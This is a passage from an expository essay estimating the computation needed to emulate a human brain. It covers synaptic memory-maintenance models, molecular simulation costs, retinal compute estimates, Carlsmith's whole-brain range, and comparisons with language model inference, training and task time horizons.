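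They then trained mice to avoid part of a slowly rotating platform where they received a shock. Mice that had ζ-stat injected into the hippocampus a day later forgot where the shock zone was, but could learn a new one normally. A protein fragment that copies KIBRA's binding site erased the memory even four weeks after training, when new molecules had already replaced the original PKMζ.

The mechanism does not explain all memory. ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not affect the mice's fear of a place where they had received a shock. Mice bred without PKMζ can still form lasting memories, apparently by using a related enzyme, PKCι/λ. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues report that lasting LTP and spatial memory depend on this family of enzymes. If different enzymes can do the same job, the rest of the brain probably depends on the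 job being done rather than on which enzyme does it, and a rule describing that job need not mention either enzyme.

Shouval and colleagues propose such a rule. Let P be the amount of protein at a synapse, I the rate at which new protein arrives, and f the fraction that is protected from breakdown:

dP/dt = I − [λ₁ × (1 − f) + λ₂ × f] × P

Unprotected protein disappears at the fast rate λ₁ and protected protein at the slow rate λ₂. The protected fraction f rises steeply from 0 to 1 as the amount of protein P passes a threshold, because proteins protect each other once there are enough of them.

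Suppose 10 molecules arrive each day, λ₁ is 0.5 per day, λ₂ is 0.1 per day, and the threshold is 50 molecules. P settles at 10/0.5 = 20 molecules without protection and at 10/0.1 = 100 with it, and both amounts are stable. If learning briefly pushes P above 50, it climbs to 100 and stays there, even though each molecule then stays for only ten days on average.

Shouval and colleagues also give a version with four equations that describes how KIBRA and PKMζ bind. It behaves much like the single equation, but it can also simulate a drug that blocks the bond, which the single equation can't do directly. *Maintenance of memory by negative feedback of synaptic protein elimination*, the published paper by Shouval, Hsieh and colleagues, predicts that memory depends on clusters of several pairs of the two proteins, because single pairs are not enough. A cluster can survive because it replaces lost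 members one at a time.

In *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) used AlphaFold 3 to predict the shape of a six-protein cluster. In the predicted structure, the drug ζ-stat attaches where one pair of proteins joins the next. The drug erased a four-week-old memory in five mice, while five untreated mice remembered. This fits the theory, but the groups were small and the cluster is still a prediction.

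The four equations would add little to the computation needed to emulate a human brain. At ten operations per equation and one update a second, which is frequent for chemistry that changes over hours, 10^15 synapses would need 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is under 1% of the corrected figure for point neurons. Storage is a bigger problem, because four extra two-byte numbers per synapse take up 8,000 terabytes, as much as the roadmap's whole storage estimate for level 4.

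All this assumes that the equations are good enough. Shouval and colleagues say they assume the full chemistry can be reduced to one variable. Their results agree qualitatively with experiments, for example on whether a synapse stays strong after a stimulus. Nobody could yet use the equations to predict how strong a particular synapse in a mouse will be next month.

### Molecules in the scan or in the running model

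Jones writes that a full account of the brain's state must include the location, number and state of the relevant molecules. This is a claim about what a scan must record. He then concludes that a simulation must work at the molecular scale, which is a claim about what the computer must calculate from moment to moment. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A scan might count the AMPA receptors and the KIBRA-PKMζ complexes at a synapse, and a modeller could convert those counts into a strength and a value for P. The running model would then need only those two numbers and the rules for changing them.

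Conversely, if all synapses of one type had the same chemistry and started in similar states, a model might have to simulate that chemistry even though the scan had not recorded it.

There are good reasons for a brain scan to record molecules. Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick* reports that each neuron has around 10,000 synapses, of which learning strengthens only a few per cent. The information lies in which synapses are strengthened, so an average for the whole cell would not capture it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes reveal very little about receptor types or ion channels, which help to determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy swells the preserved tissue until a light microscope can show its synapses, and can also label chosen molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues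 want to use such labels to set a model's parameters. They leave open whether a faithful emulation would also have to simulate molecules.

Neuroscientists disagree about what a scan would have to record. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. The table gives the main answers.

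| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does long-term memory consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a perfectly preserved brain retains enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
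| How likely is it that someone could in theory emulate an animal, with its memories, from its preserved brain and recordings of other animals? | Median 40% |
| How likely is it if they also had recordings of the same animal's brain cells? | Median 62% |

The median was 41%, but the answers formed two clusters, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so perhaps few respondents held a view near the median. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

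Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about the "critical scale", the level of detail needed to extract a memory. Most respondents thought that atomic details were unnecessary, but a majority thought that the types and locations of individual biomolecules would be needed in at least some cases. This seems to conflict with the 70.5% who favoured connections and strengths over molecular details, unless the molecules are a way of measuring synaptic strength.

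The survey has some weaknesses. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the specialists responded, and two of the three authors work outside universities, one of them at a foundation for preserving people after death. The questions about scale also concern what to read from a preserved brain, so the answers don't show that respondents favour simulating molecules.

### What a molecular simulation would take

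Molecular dynamics, the atom-by-atom method that Anton used to fold proteins, is the most detailed one in regular use. Cao points out that even simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A whole spine is far larger. Watery tissue has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres has about 10^10 atoms. With the roadmap's 10^3 operations per step, and steps of two femtoseconds, one second takes:

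10^10 atoms × 10^3 operations × 5 × 10^14 steps = 5 × 10^27 operations

At its peak speed, the whole Colossus campus would take about 12 weeks to simulate one spine for one second. Simulating 10^15 spines in real time would take 5 × 10^42 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's figure for level 10.

A method that needs less computation leaves out the water and treats each larger molecule or ion as a particle that moves at random and sometimes reacts with another. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues used it to simulate calcium entering a spine whose shape they had reconstructed from electron microscope images.

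Researchers have even simulated a complete living cell, though a very simple one. In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues published a model of a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to 493 genes. The cell is about 0.4 micrometres across, with roughly a third of the spine's volume. The model tracks the cell's genes, proteins and ribosomes, which make proteins, on a three-dimensional grid. The same group later extended the three-dimensional simulation to a full cell cycle, including growth and division.

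These simulations run more slowly than the real cell, even on graphics chips. Even if one chip could simulate a synapse this way in real time, a human brain would need 10^15 chips, about 1.5 billion times as many as Colossus has. A thousandfold improvement in the method would still leave it needing about 1.5 million times as many.

Thornburg and colleagues also dropped detail inside the single bacterial cell they modelled. They tracked molecules individually where there were few of them, such as genes and the messages copied from them. For metabolism, where there are many copies of each small molecule, they used equations for concentrations. A similar mixture might suit a synapse, with random events for its few calcium ions and averages for its more plentiful molecules.

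### Noise, and learning over months

The main reply to Jones is that molecules are too noisy for their exact behaviour to matter. Water molecules constantly knock proteins about, and synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Two runs of a brain from the same starting state would soon differ at the molecular level, yet people behave fairly consistently. Most molecular detail must therefore average out before it affects behaviour, much as Hanson's decoupling argument predicts. The brain also replaces its proteins, and a memory that survives this can't depend on particular molecules.

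Memories also survive much larger disturbances. *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients generally wake with their long-term memories and personality intact, so an emulation would not need the exact electrical activity at the moment of scanning. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which the spines on hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and grew back in the same places when the tissue warmed. Something other than the visible spine must have marked those places, perhaps molecules in the dendrite. This is another reason to include molecules in the scan.

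Surviving noise for a few hours is weaker evidence about learning over months. Cao suggests that an emulation might ignore changes to synapses when copying what a brain does over hundreds of milliseconds, though even then the changes may matter for stability. Over months, these changes determine what a person remembers.

A rule with two stable settings corrects small errors, because P drifts back to 20 or 100. But with so few molecules, P will sometimes fall below the threshold by chance, causing the synapse to lose its strength. How often this happens depends on the size of the noise, which a simple rule may get wrong. Shouval and colleagues add noise to their equations only to study its general effect.

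Suppose each strengthened synapse has a 0.01% chance per day of losing its added strength in a real brain, and a 0.1% chance in the model. After a month, 0.3% of these synapses have lost it in the brain and 3% in the model. An experiment that tests whether a few mice still avoid a shock zone would probably miss this difference. After a year, the figures are 4% and 31%, and the emulated person might be noticeably more forgetful than the original.

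It is also unclear how stable the original brain is. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* contrasts the view that stable synapses store memories with evidence of representational drift, a gradual change in which neurons respond to the same thing. If healthy brains drift, an emulation should drift too, at a similar rate and without losing what the person knows.

Researchers could look for the right rate by simulating a few synapses in molecular detail, as Beniaguev and colleagues did with a detailed neuron, and fitting a simple rule to the results. They would have to check the detailed model against real synapses followed for months. If the rule proved accurate, the emulation could use it for all 10^15 synapses, and only a small sample would need molecular simulation.

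## The retina: copying the tissue and computing its function

Even with a simple rule for each synapse's chemistry, a model must still update 10^15 synapses. An engineer who knows what a piece of tissue does can simplify further by writing a program that does the same job in another way. A functional estimate is an estimate of the computation that program needs, while a mechanistic estimate comes from counting the tissue's parts. Researchers can make both estimates for the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is better understood than that of almost any other part of the nervous system.

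### From light to spikes

A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Most are photoreceptors, the rods and cones, whose voltage changes when light hits them. They pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to about a million ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways and mostly inhibit their neighbours. The axons of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, so the brain receives all its information from the eye as ganglion cell spikes.

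A typical ganglion cell compares a small patch of the image with the ring around it. As a rough formula:

firing rate = max(0, a × (c − s))

Here c is the brightness of the patch, s is the brightness of the ring, and a is the cell's sensitivity. When the eye faces a blank wall, c equals s and the cell barely fires. When an edge makes the patch brighter than the ring, the cell fires. Other ganglion cells respond most strongly to a dark patch in a bright ring, or to changes in brightness over time, such as those caused by movement.

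Carlsmith lists several subtler computations. The retina can anticipate the position of a moving object and signal when an expected flash does not appear. It also adjusts its sensitivity as the light varies about a billionfold over a day, although a neuron's firing rate can vary only about a hundredfold.

### Two prices for one retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), treated each ganglion cell as one detector of edges or motion. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

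10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec then scaled this up by size. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and this part of his forecast was about right. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could reach 10^14 FLOP/s.

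The whole-brain figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

A mechanistic estimate for the retina needs a count of its synapses. Carlsmith found a figure of about 10^9 in a book by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, but could not tell where it came from. With the costs per part from the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, that count gives:

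- Level 4 (point neurons): 10^9 synapses × 10 operations × 10^3 steps per second = 10^13 FLOP/s
- Level 5 (compartment models): 10^9 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps per second = 10^16 FLOP/s

The level 5 figure falls to 10^15 if the 10^3 operations cover a whole millisecond. The roadmap's figure for the brain has the same ambiguity. At level 4, simulating the retina's parts therefore takes 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec's program, and at level 5 it takes between a million and ten million times as much.

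The factor of 10,000 comes from the level 4 model doing 100 times as much work per step as Moravec allows and taking 100 times as many steps. Moravec allows 100 instructions per ganglion cell, ten times a second. The level 4 model has 1,000 synapses per ganglion cell and performs ten operations on each, or 10,000 operations per step. It runs 1,000 steps a second.

Both components depend on debatable choices. Moravec used ten images a second because people cannot tell separate images apart at a faster rate. But people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and matching that would take five times as much computation. Sarpeshkar counted every synapse but allowed only about 12 multiplications per synapse per second. This gives 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, only 12 times Moravec's figure.

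An event-driven program would save little computation in the retina, because most retinal cells have graded voltages, like most roundworm neurons, and release transmitter continuously.

The two estimates of computing power are also for different tasks. Moravec's program finds edges and motion, while an accurate model of the cells would reproduce everything the ganglion cells send to the brain. A network trained to predict the ganglion cells' responses is a fairer comparison with the cell model, because it aims at the same output without simulating the cells in between.

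### Networks that predict ganglion cells

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded ganglion cells from tiger salamanders while showing the retinas natural images, jittered to imitate eye movements, and random flickering patterns. They then trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict each cell's firing rate. The first layer applies 8 filters to the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus, the second combines the results into 16 types of unit, and the third turns these into a prediction for each cell.

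The predictions were nearly as accurate as the cells' own variability allows. The usual simpler model, with one filter followed by one threshold-like function, did much worse. The network has about 150,000 parameters and the simpler model about 4,000, yet the network was more accurate after training on 25 minutes of recordings than the simpler model was after 60. The network was also more accurate on unfamiliar input, when McIntosh and colleagues trained both models on flickering patterns and tested them on natural scenes.

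Carlsmith used a 2019 version of this network to estimate the computation involved. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at over 0.7, against a limit of about 0.8 set by how consistently the retina itself responds. Running the network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a 50 × 50 pixel image.

Most of that is in the first layer. Suppose each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels and 40 frames of 10 milliseconds. It then needs 9,000 multiplications at each position, and it fits into the image at 36 × 36 positions:

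8 filters × 1,296 positions × 9,000 multiplications × 100 frames per second = 9.3 × 10^9 multiplications per second

Counting one addition for each multiplication, the total is 1.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s. All the ganglion cells share this layer, so the computation per cell depends on how many cells the network predicts. Carlsmith uses 2,500 cells, one for each pixel, and gets about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. He also considered a recurrent network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain, and would need about 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

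The convolutional network therefore needs about as much computation as the level 4 model, even though it simulates none of the cells between the light and the ganglion cells. So the 10,000-fold gap between Moravec's figure and the level 4 figure is poor evidence that leaving out the biology saves that much computation. Part of the gap probably comes from requiring every cell's firing rate in 10-millisecond steps.

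Part of it probably comes from inefficient networks too. To display their filters, McIntosh and colleagues approximated each one as a spatial pattern multiplied by a time course. Running each filter in this form would take 225 multiplications for the pattern and 40 for the time course, instead of 9,000. The whole network would shrink by less than this 34-fold reduction, because the later layers would remain, and its predictions might get worse. But the surrogates for Hay's cortical cell shrank a thousandfold once researchers looked for efficient designs, and Carlsmith thinks the retina networks may also be much larger than necessary.

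### What the networks learned untaught

McIntosh and colleagues trained their network only on images and responses, but it developed several known features of the retina. Real ganglion cells fire in brief, precisely timed bursts because inhibition arrives just after excitation and cuts it short. Positive and negative signals combined in a similar way in the network. When the team added a layer that could store information from the last ten seconds, the network also learned to adjust its firing over several seconds after a change in contrast, although its overall predictions were no more accurate.

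In a real ganglion cell, the variability of the response grows more slowly than the average response. The network reproduced this pattern when the team injected random noise during training, but not when they added it only after training.

More surprising computations also appeared. According to *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, researchers who analyzed the parts of such a network could explain how the responses to a missing flash and to an object that suddenly reverses direction arise from simpler steps.

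*Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code* (Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny, 2018) trained networks to classify objects in photographs, without using any recordings from a retina. When the early layers had very few units, much as the optic nerve has limited room for fibres, the units learned to compare a patch of the image with the ring around it. With many units in those layers, they instead responded to lines at particular angles, like cells in the visual cortex.

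A network that shows these effects may still fail outside its training conditions. The networks Carlsmith reviewed were trained on small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes, and they didn't reproduce how the activity of different cells varies together. Results from salamanders also may not apply to human retinas, which have about 20 types of ganglion cell.

Later work has addressed some of these gaps. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) reviews the field and calls deep networks the most successful models so far, though hard to interpret. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) model the cells' responses to natural films. A 2024 paper (*Author Correction*, Idrees, Manookin and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial networks can capture the retina's changing responses if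 they include the biophysical mechanisms by which neurons adapt. This is a compromise between copying the tissue and computing its function, since the networks include a few of the tissue's mechanisms and leave out the rest. One expert told Carlsmith that adaptation would add little to the total computation.

### What a retinal implant replaces

Hanson predicted in 2011 that artificial eyes would soon join cochlear implants in showing that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without simulating its physics. The best evidence so far comes from PRIMA, an implant for people with geographic atrophy. This advanced form of macular degeneration destroys photoreceptors in the centre of the retina.

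Surgeons place the implant, a chip 2 millimetres wide with 378 pixels, under the damaged area. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the image to the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into pulses of current that stimulate the bipolar cells above it.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 38 participants, 32 of whom could be tested after a year. Twenty-six of the 32 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before the operation, and the average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters. Twenty-seven used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words.

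Without zoom, the participants' average acuity was 20/417, so they had to stand 20 feet from something a person with normal sight can make out from 417 feet. With zoom and other image processing, the best participant reached 20/42. A questionnaire about the effect of poor vision on their lives showed no clear change, though Holz and colleagues think it may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer analysed the data.

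Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that 14 of the 18 participants who could be assessed after three years had gained at least 15 letters. This result excludes the other 20 of the original 38 participants, so it may overstate how well the benefit lasts. The company now sells the device in Europe and the United Kingdom and is waiting for a decision in the United States.

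PRIMA does very little of the retina's computation. Its projector runs at 30 frames a second, so the chip delivers about 11,000 brightness values per second. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* notes that most of the inner retina's neurons survive the loss of the photoreceptors. The implant stimulates the bipolar cells, and living tissue carries out the later stages of retinal processing.

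The result still supports Hanson on one point. A photoreceptor detects light through a long chain of chemical reactions, and PRIMA replaces that whole chain with a photodiode. Average acuity without zoom matched the limit set by pixel size, so the missing chemistry does not seem to limit how well patients read letters.

A stronger test would be an implant that computes the retina's output itself and sends it straight to the ganglion cells. An earlier device, Argus II, stimulated ganglion cells, but its coarse electrodes also activated axons passing by from other parts of the retina. This distorted the image, and the best reported acuity was about 20/1,260. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that engineers could compute the right signals if they could connect to the fibres of the optic nerve one by one. Hanson's forecast of a complete artificial eye therefore remains unfulfilled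 because engineers can't yet make those connections.

### Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain

Carlsmith applied both methods to the whole brain. He wanted to know how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which is less than copying a particular brain. His mechanistic estimate has two main parts:

- Synapses: 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s
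- Neurons: 10^11 neurons × 100 to 10^6 FLOP/s = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure for neurons allows one operation every 10 milliseconds, and the high one covers a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. Carlsmith thinks learning adds at most a similar amount, and that slower or less targeted signals, such as neuropeptides, add little. His overall range is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21.

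The bottom of this range equals the compute needed for a single retina at level 4. The difference comes mostly from counting only the spikes that arrive, as an event-driven program does. Carlsmith acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on this choice. Even one operation per synapse per millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also explains how counting parts can give far too high a figure. A V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Counting parts can also give too low a figure if the model leaves out something the brain's tasks depend on.

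For his functional estimates, Carlsmith scaled up the retina in several ways. The table shows the results in FLOP/s.

| Estimate for the retina | Scaled by neurons (10^3 to 10^4) | Scaled by volume (4 × 10^3 to 10^5) | Scaled by synapses (10^5 to 10^6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Convolutional network: 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 10^18 to 10^19 |
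| Recurrent network: 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The functional method's estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, a wider range than the mechanistic method gives. Carlsmith treats the networks' high figures as only weak evidence that his main range is too low.

### From retina to cortex

The choice of scaling factor alone can change the answer a thousandfold. Moravec preferred to scale by volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures, and preferred to scale by neuron count. But by the counts above, the retina has about ten synapses per neuron, while the brain has between 1,000 and 10,000. Scaling by neuron count therefore assumes that a cortical cell with thousands of inputs needs no more computation than an average retinal cell with ten. The volume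 ratio is also uncertain, because published figures for the retina's size make the brain 4,000 to 100,000 times as large.

The tissues also work differently. Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, from the photoreceptors to the optic nerve, while the cortex has far more connections that loop back. The retina probably changes less with experience, so an estimate based on it may leave out most of the computation needed for learning. Moravec argued that evolution has packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation. None of these arguments provides a number, and several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they had some sympathy with scaling up.

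A deeper problem is that a functional estimate requires knowing what the tissue computes. In the retina, a researcher can record the ganglion cells and check a program's output against theirs. The visual cortex has no single output to check against, and researchers disagree about what its areas compute. Carlsmith considered using object-recognition programs, which can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second. That is about half the computation the retina network needs to predict the responses of 2,500 ganglion cells, even though each colour image has 20 times as many pixels as that network's input.

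The visual cortex clearly does at least as much as a small patch of retina, since it also judges distance, follows motion, guides the hands and learns. The comparison shows how strongly the estimate of required computation depends on the task someone chooses.

Predicting the activity of cortical neurons avoids having to choose a task, but the predictions are less accurate than in the retina. In a study that Carlsmith cites, a network trained to classify images accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in a monkey's primary visual cortex, and a network trained directly on the recordings accounted for 49.8%. Higher accuracy might not reveal what the cortex computes. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on the same recordings from the visual cortex of freely moving mice. More accurate networks tended to represent more about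 the scene, but the internal units of networks with similar scores could represent substantially different things. Each network requires a certain number of FLOP/s, but we cannot tell from the scores alone which network, if any, computes what the cortex does.

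## Language models: human tasks at a fraction of an emulation's computation

We can check a translation, a proof or a computer program without knowing what the visual cortex computes. For work that people do in text, we can therefore compare the computation a machine uses with the computation needed to emulate a person doing the same task. Some language models have published sizes, so the figure for them is close to a measurement, but we can only estimate the figure for an emulation because nobody has emulated a person.

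### Two operations per parameter

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, it passes lists of numbers through dozens of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying a list x by a table of trained numbers w, the parameters:

y_i = Σ w_ij × x_j

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the program adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter per token. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, the active ones, so the formula becomes:

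FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for download in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. It needs 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones. In a standard model with 80 layers, each 6,000 numbers wide, attention takes about 1.9 million operations for every earlier token. After 10,000 tokens, that would add about a quarter to GLM-5's figure, and after 100,000 it would more than triple it. Many newer models save work by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. An error of this size matters little when the gaps are as large as these:

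| What runs | FLOP/s | Multiple of GLM-5's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 at 50 tokens a second | 4 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Level 4, event-driven, one spike per neuron per second | 10^16 | 2,500 |
| Level 4, corrected figure | 10^19 | 2.5 million |
| Level 5 | 10^22 | 2.5 billion |
| Level 6 | 10^25 | 2.5 trillion |

The roadmap's printed figure for level 4 would make the multiple 250,000. GLM-5 also uses less than half of 10^13 FLOP/s, the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

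### The cost of a finished task

A model and a person work at different speeds, so the computation for a completed task is a better comparison. The AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1-0528 model in May 2025, it reported that the model answered 87.5% of the 2025 questions correctly, using 23,000 tokens per question on average. The model has 37 billion active parameters, which gives:

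- R1-0528: 23,000 × 2 × 3.7 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^15 operations
- Level 4 for 12 minutes: 10^19 × 720 = 7.2 × 10^21 operations
- Level 5 for 12 minutes: 10^22 × 720 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

The emulation needs about 4 million times as much computation as the language model at level 4, and about 4 billion times as much at level 5. The previous version of R1 used 12,000 tokens per question and scored 70%, so the newer version's higher score took about twice the computation.

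Longer jobs use many more tokens, because a model working as an agent reads files, runs commands and rereads its own notes. A level 4 emulation would take 9.7 × 10^23 operations to do 27 hours of work. GLM-5 could process 12 trillion tokens with that much computation, about 40% as many as Z.ai trained it on. If an agent running on GLM-5 processed a billion tokens, it would need 1/12,000 of the emulation's computation. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but a model a hundred times as large as GLM-5 would still need only 1/120 of the emulation's computation for the same number of tokens.

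### Training

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model. After each prediction, the program works backwards through the layers. It spends two operations per parameter on passing the error back and two more on working out how to correct the parameter. Together with the original two, this gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Leading models may need more, but less than many people assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations. In real time, that budget would run a human emulation for:

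- Level 4: 10^26 / 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about four months
- Level 5: 10^26 / 10^22 = 10^4 seconds, or just under three hours
- Level 6: 10^26 / 10^25 = 10 seconds

The roadmap's printed figure would extend the level 4 run to about three years.

backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. A reply there points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models may have used more than 10^26. The figure covers only the run that produced each model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, says developers also need enormous computing power for experiments and generating training data.

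An emulation of an adult needs no training run, because the scan would include what the person had already learned. A fair comparison should therefore add a share of the training computation to each token a language model produces. If users generate only as many tokens as the model trained on, training adds six operations per parameter per token to the two needed to run the model. The gap at level 4 then falls from a factor of 2.5 million to about 600,000. Popular models may process far more text than they trained on, in which case training adds less to each token.

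### Which jobs the models can do

These ratios are fair comparisons only where the model does the same job as the person, and contest questions cover a narrow range of tasks. The AI evaluator METR covers a wider range with its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each model that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

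In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

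If a program can check the result of a task and attempts succeed independently, a 50% success rate only doubles the computation per finished task, because two attempts are enough on average. Retrying helps less when judging the result is the hard part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

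Models perform worse on ordinary work than the horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These results don't contradict METR's measurements, because real assignments are messier than test tasks and a horizon at 80% is always shorter than one at 50%. But they do show that a company can't assume it is safe to hand over a 27-hour job.

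The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests models on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the human professional's.

A model's computation can be fairly compared with an emulated freelancer's only on projects that the model completes to this standard. There is no ratio yet for the projects it fails. The model might complete some of them on a second attempt, but others may be beyond it however many tokens it uses.

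### Learning and movement

People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and GLM-5 trained on over 200,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is uneven, since the child also sees, touches and acts, while the model learns many languages and the facts of several professions. But no one has trained a language model to a 13-year-old's general competence on so few words.

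The brain learns from less text than a language model, but running a level 4 emulation for 13 years would take 4 × 10^27 operations, 600 times as many as training GLM-5. The brain may need less text partly because it does much more computation per word. If so, a model that learned as efficiently from data might need much more computation than today's models, which would narrow the gap in computation between models and emulations.

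Continual learning is another difference. A person's synapses change all day, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes in a file or in the text it is working on, but reading a note about a skill is different from having practised it. The main obstacle to continual learning is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. The extra arithmetic is a lesser obstacle, because training on a token takes only three times as much computation as reading it. Nobody knows how much computation a good solution would need. Even if it multiplied the model's computation by 1,000, a level 4 emulation would still need 2,500 times as much as the model.

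Controlling a body is further from what language models do. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) suggests that intelligence first evolved to predict the world in order to move through it, and that other abilities came later. A language model can write a correct account of how to catch a ball, but to catch one, a person has to combine vision, balance and the movement of dozens of muscles within a fraction of a second.

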